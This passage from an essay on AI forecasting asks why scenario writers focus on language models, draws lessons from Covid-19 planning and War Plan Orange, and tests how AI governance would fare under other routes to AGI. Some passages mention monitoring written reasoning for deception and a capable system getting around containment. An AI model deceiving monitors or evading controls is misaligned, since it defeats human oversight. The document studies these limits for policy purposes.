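Neill distinguishes informational cascades, like those in the urn experiment, from reputational ones. Concern for reputation could affect people who write AI scenarios. An analyst who wrote about language models in 2026 and was wrong would have made the same mistake as many others, while one who wrote about brain emulation and was wrong might look foolish. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a model in which business managers copy one another to protect their reputation for ability. Few AI analysts would admit to doing the same, so it is unknown whether they do.

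### How well the model fits scenario writers

The cascade model assumes that people see others' choices but not the reasons for them. Scenario writers usually publish their reasons, often at length. *AI 2027* came with supporting research on its forecasts, and Cotra published her spreadsheet so that anyone could change the inputs. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people can see all the earlier clues. In that model, a wrong consensus doesn't last, because contrary evidence keeps accumulating and eventually changes what people do.

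This protection works only if readers check the reasons. A minister's adviser who sees that three respected teams all expect language models to reach AGI may not read the appendices, and would then be in much the same position as someone in the queue. Even specialists rely on trust to some extent, as Karnofsky acknowledged doing for his own view of timelines.

The model also gives each person a separate clue, whereas most AI forecasters look at the same public evidence, including Kaplan's scaling laws, METR's time horizons and the latest AI models. If ten people read the same graph and agree, they may not be copying one another, but their agreement provides little more evidence than one careful reading would. An error in the graph would mislead all ten.

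### Connections among the writers

Several of the scenarios compared earlier share authors or advisers, and many of the arguments also appeared on LessWrong, the forum where Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like*.

They also share funders. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra and Davidson while they built their timeline models, and it funded Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and RAND. If a funder's staff believe that AI will come soon from existing companies, they may be more likely to support people who study that possibility. This could narrow the field even if no researcher changed their mind, because those with other interests may not get grants.

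However, Open Philanthropy also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, which produced much of the early variety in scenarios. Two other groups it funded, the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI, published results that challenged Cotra's. LessWrong published objections by nostalgebraist and Byrnes. A community simply enforcing one opinion would not have funded or published so many of its critics.

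These connections matter more when someone treats the number of scenarios as evidence. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them gives about as much information as this number of independent forecasts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine later works remain after excluding those chosen as likely exceptions. If their forecasts had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide as much evidence as about 3.5 independent forecasts, and at 0.5, as much as 1.8. These correlations are invented because nobody has measured the real one, but it must be well above zero for works that share authors, advisers and data.

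### What researchers work on

Scenario writers also take their ideas from AI research, which had concentrated on one family of methods before GPT-3. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, analysed the topics of AI papers posted online and found that their variety had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential, and it specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation.

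Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2023), Rajiv Movva and colleagues examined almost 17,000 papers on language models and found that half of the first authors in 2023 were newcomers from parts of computer science outside natural language processing.

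Herding would produce these figures, but so would a sensible response to success. If one method suddenly solves problems that others can't, many researchers ought to switch to it. Klinger's team also measured research topics rather than beliefs, and a researcher can work on deep learning because the jobs are there while privately expecting something else to reach AGI.

The concentration still affects what scenario writers know. A writer looking for recent results to extrapolate will find thousands of papers on language models and a handful on agents that learn language from scratch in a simulated kindergarten, so even one who reads a fair sample of the research will think mostly about language models.

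### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can also succeed because it suits the computers and software already available, even if it isn't better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example was neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the key methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors do calculations one after another, while neural networks need many simple ones done at once. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed largely for video games, were good at this. In 2012 Google needed 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

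Before that change, someone judging by results would have dismissed neural networks for the wrong reason. The same could now happen to a brain-like system that needs memory and computation in the same place, or to a method that can't keep thousands of graphics chips busy, because poor results from either would partly reflect the chips.

But Hooker's argument only partly counts against the scenarios, because they forecast what will happen, and suitable hardware is a real advantage. If two methods are equally good and only one runs well on the chips that companies own, that one will probably reach AGI first. The hardware lottery weakens the inference from "language models have the best results" to "language models are the best design", but it leaves the forecast mostly intact. It also differs from an information cascade, because each new data centre makes it more expensive to change course.

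### Why the current method looks final

Jensen, Danks and colleagues wrote *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) for the Computing Community Consortium, which helps plan American computing research. They observe that a dominant paradigm tends to look like the end point, and everything earlier like preparation for it. Symbolic AI, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each seemed to begin a new age, and each eventually gave way to something else.

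They give three reasons. Early supporters draw attention to what a new method can do, and its limits become visible only later. Researchers are busy using the method and have little time to ask what comes next. And a successor is hard to recognise until it has succeeded. None of these requires researchers to copy one another, so a whole field could narrow its focus without herding.

This is a historical judgment by a committee of mostly academic authors, who also ask for public money for alternatives. Their history is persuasive as a warning, but three past replacements aren't enough to predict when the next will come. Each replacement also built on earlier methods, so a successor to language models might keep much of the technology behind them.

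The consortium did show that people can name alternatives when someone asks. After discussions with AI experts in early 2025, Jensen and colleagues described six research directions, which had to be possible but not necessarily likely:

- systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning
- brain-like hardware
- AI that learns through a body
- teams of specialised agents
- AI designed around human partners
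- quantum AI

Each description had to include a goal and a way of building the system. Some of these directions could easily use language models, and brain emulation isn't on the list, but CFG's published parameters had nothing comparable.

Companies that profit from language models have little reason to correct the impression that the method is final. Jensen and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On this view, every tenfold increase in spending buys the same additional amount of intelligence. OpenAI needs investors' money, so it benefits if they believe this. The claim might still be true. Kaplan's scaling laws also came from OpenAI, and they held up when other laboratories built larger models.

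Some scenario writers have had a financial interest in AI. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI around the time he published *Situational Awareness*. Kokotajlo's scenarios are harder to attribute to company influence, because he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* before he worked at OpenAI, and *AI 2027* after leaving and publicly criticising the company.

### Did writers change before the evidence was strong?

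A published scenario could come from a careful update or from imitation, and the text alone can't show which. Timing helps, because only someone who adopts a view once it is popular could be following the crowd.

Branwen and Kokotajlo pass this test fairly easily because they took GPT-3 seriously early despite its cool reception. They may still have influenced each other or drawn on the same small group of enthusiasts.

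The institutions are harder to judge because they published their work between 2023 and 2026. By then language models had much stronger results and were also much more fashionable, so both explanations predict what the institutions did.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would make a better test, because it increased people's attention to language models far more than it advanced the technology. OpenAI had made it by further training an existing model, and developers had been able to pay for similar models for months. GPT-4, which was clearly more capable, didn't come out until March 2023. If scenario writers had dropped other routes between the two releases, familiarity would be a better explanation than technical evidence.

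The available works are too few to show that herding or availability explains the change. Kilian's team published its varied set of scenarios just before ChatGPT, and the sets that left out routes other than language models came later, but different people wrote them. Katja Grace's two surveys of researchers don't help either, since they were more than a year apart and GPT-4 appeared in between. To test this, someone would need to compare what the same writers left out of scenarios they published before and after ChatGPT.

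### Did they reach the view independently?

If people with different evidence separately reach the same conclusion, they are unlikely to have imitated each other. This happened to some extent at the beginning. Christiano reasoned from what researchers could usefully work on, Branwen from scaling curves, and Cotra from the computing power of the brain. Their conclusions partly overlapped, and only Branwen argued mainly from the success of text prediction.

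Later scenarios show much less sign of independence. CFG and RAND both drew on earlier scenarios. This is normal scholarship and better than ignoring earlier work, but it means the later reports add little independent support for the choice of route.

Experts voted on the British government's set of scenarios, which makes it look more independent. But none of the options concerned the kind of AI system, so the experts' agreement on the final five scenarios doesn't show that they agreed on the route.

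To measure independence properly, researchers would need to know what each writer thought before reading the others. Nobody seems to have recorded this. For the next set of scenarios, it would be easy to ask every team member to write down a probability for each route before the first meeting.

### Does the neglect exceed their own doubt?

A writer who thinks other routes are hopeless has a good reason to leave them out. But if a writer sees a serious chance that language models will fall short and still leaves out the other routes, the evidence for language models can't fully explain the omission.

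RAND's researchers, British officials and the colleagues Byrnes describes all acknowledge that other routes are possible, but then mostly discuss language models. Other routes still had about a one-in-six chance after the previous section's illustrative update, yet they take up less than a sixth of the pages in most later scenarios.

Some of the gap has good explanations other than psychological error. For example, many scenarios end too early to include brain emulation, and many hybrid systems still have a language model at the centre. But these reasons don't explain why scenarios leave out brain-like learning or agents that learn from scratch, which could come sooner and would require different decisions.

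For those two routes, availability seems a better explanation than herding. A writer who rejected brain-like learning because others did would probably defend the rejection when challenged. But Byrnes describes people who readily accept the possibility and then stop thinking about it. Similarly, the students accepted that cars have "other problems" but then gave them too little weight. Some of the people Byrnes describes may only have agreed out of politeness, though.

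The records of scenario teams could help distinguish herding from availability. If someone proposed a chapter on brain-like learning and the others talked them out of it because no respected forecaster took it seriously, that would be herding. If nobody mentioned it, availability would be more likely. CFG published most of its parameters but not the suggestions it turned down, and the other teams published less.

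In a simple experiment, half of a group of scenario writers would divide 100% between language models and "any other route", while the rest would divide it among language models, four named alternatives and "any other route". If the second group gave routes other than language models a much higher total than the first group did, the writers would be making the same mistake as the students and the mechanics. Each writer could then outline six scenarios, which would show whether assigning a higher probability to other routes leads anyone to write about them.

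## What planning for one route costs in preparedness

If language models reach AGI first, leaving the other routes out of scenarios will have done very little harm. The harm would come if another route got there first, and nobody can measure it in advance. But governments have planned for other dangers around a single scenario, and some of those plans have since been tested by real events.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

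In *Module 1 report*, the first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. For some fifteen years, officials had ranked pandemic flu as the most serious civil emergency Britain faced. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, they told him there was a 3% chance of a flu pandemic in any year and that a bad one might kill 750,000 people. At 3% a year, the chance of at least one in a decade is about 26%, so it made sense to plan for flu. Hallett agrees that flu was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk.

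The British government's 2019 risk assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease. In one, flu made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a new disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials had modelled the new disease on SARS, a coronavirus that infected only about 8,000 people across several countries in 2002 and 2003. By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain, far fewer than in the flu scenario but over a thousand times as many as in the other. Officials had never considered a new disease of this kind killing so many people.

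Officials left a coronavirus pandemic out of the 2019 assessment because they assumed that flu could represent every pandemic. They ruled out a risk as too unlikely only if its chance was below 1 in 100,000 over one to two years, and after the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, a large coronavirus outbreak would surely have exceeded that threshold.

Because Britain had planned for flu, nobody had built a system to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them on a national scale. Health workers routinely did this for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, but planners treated those outbreaks and pandemics as separate subjects. They hadn't prepared for mass quarantine or studied what a lockdown would do to schools and the economy. Ministers virtually abandoned the government's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, as soon as they needed it. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned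 for the wrong pandemic*, planners had also hoped to use antiviral drugs until a vaccine was ready, which is reasonable for flu. Britain didn't learn from Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, which had drawn lessons from SARS and MERS.

British officials believed they had covered diseases other than flu. They described the flu strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything", and wrote in several risk assessments that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for this plan, but the government never produced it, and she isn't satisfied that it existed. A caveat about other architectures in an AI scenario has the same weakness, because it shows that someone thought of the possibility but gives nobody a plan to use when it happens.

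Some of the preparation for flu did carry over to Covid. Civil servants had drafted an emergency powers bill for a flu pandemic, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Hospitals drew on the flu stockpile of protective equipment, although it contained no gowns. Hallett also commends the strategy's aims, which included limiting damage to society and the economy as well as to health. However, the Oxford vaccine owed more to work on MERS, a neglected disease. Its developers had already tested a MERS vaccine and adapted the same method.

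Hancock told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a smaller mistake than planning to cope with mass illness and death instead of trying to prevent them. He had been the responsible minister for 18 months when the pandemic began, so he had a reason to blame a doctrine he inherited, but his argument is good. A country that had seriously planned to stop a flu pandemic would probably have built some capacity for mass testing and tracing, which it could have used against Covid-19. Planning for the wrong scenario does less harm if it leads people to build things that other scenarios also require.

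### A single plan that worked

Concentrated planning served the US Navy well. Between the world wars, the navy prepared mainly for a war with Japan, under a series of plans called War Plan Orange. Officers at the Naval War College rehearsed this war repeatedly in war games. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from the end of 1941, later said that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks.

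Nimitz was exaggerating, since the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised almost everyone, but the planning did change what the navy built. In early versions of the plan, the fleet would sail straight across the Pacific to the Philippines. Games and studies suggested that it would arrive short of fuel and far from any repair yard, so by the mid-1930s planners preferred to capture islands one by one and use them as bases. For this the navy and the marines needed floating dry docks, ships that could refuel at sea, and methods for landing troops on defended beaches. The historian Edward Miller argued in *War Plan Orange* (1991) that the United States won with much the same strategy.

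The navy's concentration on the Pacific still left it less prepared for war in the Atlantic. In the first half of 1942, German submarines sank hundreds of merchant ships off the American coast and in the Caribbean, partly because the navy had too few escort ships and was slow to organise coastal convoys. It might have done worse if it had planned only for war with Japan. American planners also kept plans for wars with other countries, and from 1939 they wrote five "Rainbow" plans for wars against different combinations of enemies. The plan they used after Pearl Harbor gave priority to defeating Germany.

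Neither case shows how often planning around one scenario fails. People remember both because the results were dramatic, and nobody has counted the single-scenario plans that turned out to be adequate. The effect of choosing one scenario is also hard to separate from other causes. Many countries with different plans suffered badly from Covid-19, and the United States could build far more ships than Japan.

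The cases are more useful for showing how a sensible plan can go wrong. Both groups concentrated on the danger they had most reason to expect, and the navy was luckier. But the navy also played out its one war in many different ways, which exposed mistakes in the plan, while British officials relied on a single version of a bad flu pandemic. The navy also knew who its opponent was and could count the opponent's ships. AI planners share that advantage only partly, because they can study language models but can't inspect a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered.

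### Four policies under other routes

Much of AI policy assumes that dangerous AI will learn from human text and come from enormous training runs on scarce chips inside a few large companies. This describes the leading systems in 2026 well. The table gives a rough judgment of how well four kinds of policy would work if AGI came by another route.

| Policy | Large agents trained from scratch | Brain-like learning with little computation | Brain emulation |
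|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds | Work | Fail | Fail |
| Chip controls | Work | Fail | Weaken |
| Oversight of a few large companies | Mostly works | Fails | Weakens |
| Safety methods that rely on text training | Weaken | Mostly fail | Mostly fail |

Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk" by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

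A large agent trained from scratch would cross these thresholds as easily as a language model would, although lawyers might dispute whether the legal definitions cover it. SB 53 applies to models trained on "a broad data set", and an agent's own experience in a simulated world may not count as one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An agent that controlled robots very well but could do none of these things might not qualify.

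A brain emulation may have no training run to measure. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain at the level of its spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. At that rate, an emulation would use 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months, but it would use them to think, and the thresholds count only computation used for training.

With the evolutionary route, officials would also have to decide which compute figure to use. If a company trained a million small networks with 10²⁰ FLOP each and kept the best one, the whole search would take 10²⁶ FLOP, but the winning network's own training would be 100,000 times below the EU threshold. A network of narrow services could stay under the threshold more easily, because no single program in it would need to be large.

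The EU can partly remedy this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above the threshold. But officials first have to find out that the model exists, and the Act's definition leaves out models that developers are still using only for research. Byrnes expects that a brain-like system may still be at that stage when it becomes superintelligent.

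Chip controls depend even more on the amount of computation a project needs. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Such rules can slow a project that needs tens of thousands of chips, whatever kind of network it is training, but they can't do much about a project that needs only one. In 2023 the restrictions reached Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, and the company soon offered Chinese customers a slightly slower version. Chip controls wouldn't stop anyone from scanning a brain, but they could limit how many copies of an emulation its owners ran, and how fast.

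Oversight of large companies works well when everyone knows which companies matter. METR's staff could examine Anthropic's progress from the inside because Anthropic was an obvious place to look. The same companies might well lead in large agents trained from scratch, perhaps alongside newcomers such as Silver's. A brain emulation could come from a neuroscience institute that no AI regulator has dealt with. But a project with rooms full of microscopes would be hard to miss, so officials could probably extend their oversight to it in time. Oversight would be much harder if tens of thousands of small groups could each train a dangerous system.

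Many safety methods depend on the AI having learned from human writing. Researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, train it on documents that describe good behaviour, and have other language models check its work. An agent that learned by acting in a simulated world would not necessarily reason in English. Tools that examine a network's internal activity might still work after a lot of adjustment. A brain-like system might also keep learning after its developers tested it, so it could later acquire a dangerous skill that it lacked during the test.

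An emulated person could explain their reasoning in words, but the explanation might be as incomplete or dishonest as anyone else's. Retraining the person would also raise serious ethical questions. Restricting a system's internet access, keeping copies secure and being able to switch it off don't depend on text, so these precautions remain useful under every route unless the system is capable enough to get around them.

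Rules written for language models could encourage other routes. A company that wants to avoid a compute threshold has another reason to look for methods that need less computation. Byrnes sees a similar danger in public campaigns against AI. Researchers trying to replace language models can truthfully tell campaigners that they don't like language models either, and win support for work that Byrnes considers more dangerous.

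### A system far below the thresholds

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could reach human level, starting from nothing, with 1,000 times less computation than companies were using to train language models in 2022. PaLM, a large model that Google announced that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by 1,000 gives

2.5 × 10²⁴ / 1,000 = 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The EU threshold is 4,000 times this figure, and California's is 40,000 times. Byrnes's comparison was with GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is still only 1/500 of the EU threshold.

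Legislators couldn't solve the problem by lowering the compute threshold. In 2020 OpenAI used about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters. The same amount of computation now costs a few thousand dollars. A threshold low enough to cover Byrnes's system would also cover many student projects and small companies, and officials couldn't tell which of them was dangerous.

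Few researchers share Byrnes's guess, which rests mainly on his views about what the brain computes. Cotra's model gave almost no probability to a requirement this low. One obvious difficulty is that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, and storing even one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a large gaming card. But even if Byrnes's guess were too low by a factor of 100, the system would need 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the EU threshold would still be 40 times too high.

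Byrnes thinks regulating people who experiment with small models and publish the results would be close to hopeless, and he expects most current proposals for governing AI to help only slightly with a system that learns like a brain. If he is right, a scenario about such a system is of limited use to regulators. It is more useful to safety researchers. Before such a system exists, they could study how brains produce motives such as kindness or curiosity and develop secure ways to test it.

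### The case for concentrating on language models

Planners have limited time. Katharine Hammond, who ran the British unit responsible for the national risk assessments, told Hallett's inquiry that her staff realistically couldn't have handled several pandemic scenarios, and that it wasn't reasonable to plan for everything. AI policy teams are often small too. If language models may reach AGI within a year or two, spending a month on brain emulation would take time away from a much more urgent problem.

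Scenarios about undiscovered methods can also be too vague to use. "Somebody finds a better learning algorithm" doesn't help an official decide whom to inspect or what to buy. A writer who makes the scenario more specific has to invent most of the details. A vivid story about a cheap route to superintelligence might also do harm by persuading more people to try it.

Perhaps the best argument for concentrating on one route is that many precautions work whichever route succeeds. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whatever kind of AI designed them. Secure power grids and hospital computers are harder to attack by any method. Several British officials drew a similar lesson from Covid-19. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the Hallett inquiry that it was impossible to keep a specific response ready for every disease,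 but that some general capabilities were always important.

These arguments justify putting most of the effort into language models and general precautions. They are less convincing as reasons to ignore the other routes, because a precaution can seem general when it isn't. Incident reporting, for example, sounds useful under any route, but SB 53 requires reports only from developers that have crossed, or started to cross, the compute threshold. A small group with a brain-like system could have a serious accident and not have to report it to California under that law. British planners made a similar mistake when they assumed that preparing for flu would prepare them for anything.

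This kind of mistake is hard to notice without a particular alternative in mind. Anyone who compares SB 53 with Byrnes's scenario will see the gap in a few minutes, but would probably miss it after reading ten more scenarios about language models. A scenario can be useful even if half its details are wrong, provided it shows which policies depend on an assumption that might fail. Hallett's inquiry similarly concluded in its second main report that decision-makers can act faster if they have considered more possible scenarios beforehand, according to East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

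### When preparation is worth the cost

By the rule introduced earlier, preparing for a route is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than the cost, *C*. People who argue about neglected risks often put the whole disaster in place of *B*, the loss that preparing would avert, which makes almost any preparation look worthwhile. It helps to separate the total loss, *L*, from the share of it that preparation would prevent, *r*:

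*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The share *r* should include only what route-specific work adds to the general precautions. Rearranging the rule shows that the work is worthwhile only if *r* is at least *C* / (*p* × *L*). All the figures in this table are invented.

| Probability of the route | Loss if nobody prepares for it | Cost of preparing | Share of the loss that preparation must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
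| 4% | $1 trillion | $10 million | 0.025% |
| 0.4% | $1 trillion | $10 million | 0.25% |
| 4% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 2.5% |
| 4% | $10 billion | $10 million | 2.5% |
| 0.4% | $10 billion | $10 million | 25% |
| 0.4% | $10 billion | $1 billion | More than 100%, so never worthwhile |

In the top row, $10 million would pay for a small research team for several years, and the team would have to prevent only 0.025% of the loss to justify the expense. But if Byrnes is right that little can be done about a cheap brain-like system, the team might not manage even that. The rule is also dangerous when losses are very large, because someone who values the survival of humanity at a thousand trillion dollars can use it to justify preparing for almost anything, including routes that are close to impossible.

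A better test is whether the money or time would do more good elsewhere. In the earlier illustrative update, language models were about 20 times as likely as any one rival, so a month's work on a rival route would have to prevent 20 times as large a share of the loss to be equally valuable. That would be hard to believe if both routes had received the same attention, but it is much more plausible when a team is choosing between the first detailed study of brain-like learning for policymakers and another scenario about language models.

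Two equally likely routes can also deserve very different amounts of preparation today if one would give more warning than the other. Researchers will probably emulate a mouse years before they emulate a person, so governments could spend very little on emulation now and start serious work after the first mouse emulation. Waiting is much riskier with brain-like learning if Byrnes is right about how quickly it could advance.

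### Adding other routes to a scenario set

A team that already uses morphological analysis can add the route to its list of uncertainties, as Kilian's team did. CFG, for example, could add a tenth parameter for whether the first AGI has a text-trained model at its core. This would double the number of combinations, but the work would grow much less, because CFG ruled out many combinations at once. It looked for implausible or irrelevant pairs and triplets of parameters, discarded every combination that contained one, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. Nine parameters form 36 pairs, and a tenth would add nine more.

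The team would also have to check its old pruning rules. For example, CFG's rule against an arms race without automated AI research makes sense only if the new parameter is set to "yes". Adding the parameter early is best, because rebuilding a finished set of scenarios would take far more work. The whole project ran from August 2024 to April 2025 and involved 20 outside experts.

Each major route could then have one developed scenario, which could be shorter than *AI 2027*. A few pages would be enough to describe who builds the system, what they need to buy, how quickly it improves, what might go wrong and which existing policies wouldn't apply. The team should also give the routes probabilities that add up to 100%, to avoid the inflated estimates that Tetlock found.

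Traditional methods work poorly with more than about eight scenarios, but Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommend an alternative called scenario network mapping. About 20 people spend several days drawing a diagram of 30 to 50 linked scenarios, with arrows showing how one development could cause another. The diagram might show that cheaper brain scanning helps both emulation and brain-like learning, a link that people writing each scenario separately would probably miss. The method is good for finding connections, but a minister is unlikely to read 50 scenarios, so someone would still have to choose a few to develop.

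Experts saw the need for more useful forecasts before most of the narrowing to language models happened. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked specialists which questions about AI forecasting mattered most, and twelve of them rated the resulting list. They ranked how to make forecasts guide action among the highest priorities. The paper also noted that researchers had made little effort to forecast forms of advanced AI other than human-level machine intelligence, such as Drexler's AI services, or to compare their likelihood.

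One way to act on a scenario is to watch for warning signs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their plans if AI can complete several-week software projects without help or automates more than half of AI research. These are good signs of fast progress, but they wouldn't show that AI development had moved to a different route. The next table lists a possible sign for each of five routes, with a rough guess at how much notice it would give.

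| Route | Possible warning sign | Likely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | An emulated mouse remembers something that the original mouse had learned | Years |
| Brain-like learning | A system with no pre-training learns an unfamiliar job from about as much experience as a person needs | Two years at most, if Byrnes is right |
| Agents trained from scratch | An agent that has never seen human text learns to follow spoken instructions outside its simulated world | Months or years |
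| Evolutionary search | An automated search produces a learning algorithm that beats the best human designs on entirely new tasks | Unclear |
| Symbolic and hybrid systems | A leading system performs just as well after its developers replace its language model with a much smaller one | Unclear |

A stall in language models would also be worth watching for. If METR's time horizons stopped growing for a year while companies kept increasing their spending, every other route would become more likely, even if none of them had produced anything new.

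Somebody has to look for these signs. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, Britain's emergency strategy should set out how the technology and skills needed would differ between scenarios, and officials should reassess it at least every three years. Three years is too long for AI, but a government institute could cheaply check a list like this every few months. For each sign, it could decide in advance which experts to call, which rules to change and what research to fund.

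Watching for signs would work best for emulation, where they are clear and probably early. For brain-like learning, a promising result might look like another odd paper about a toy problem, and experts might still be arguing about it when the system surpassed them. The institute would need its tests for such a system ready before it saw the sign.
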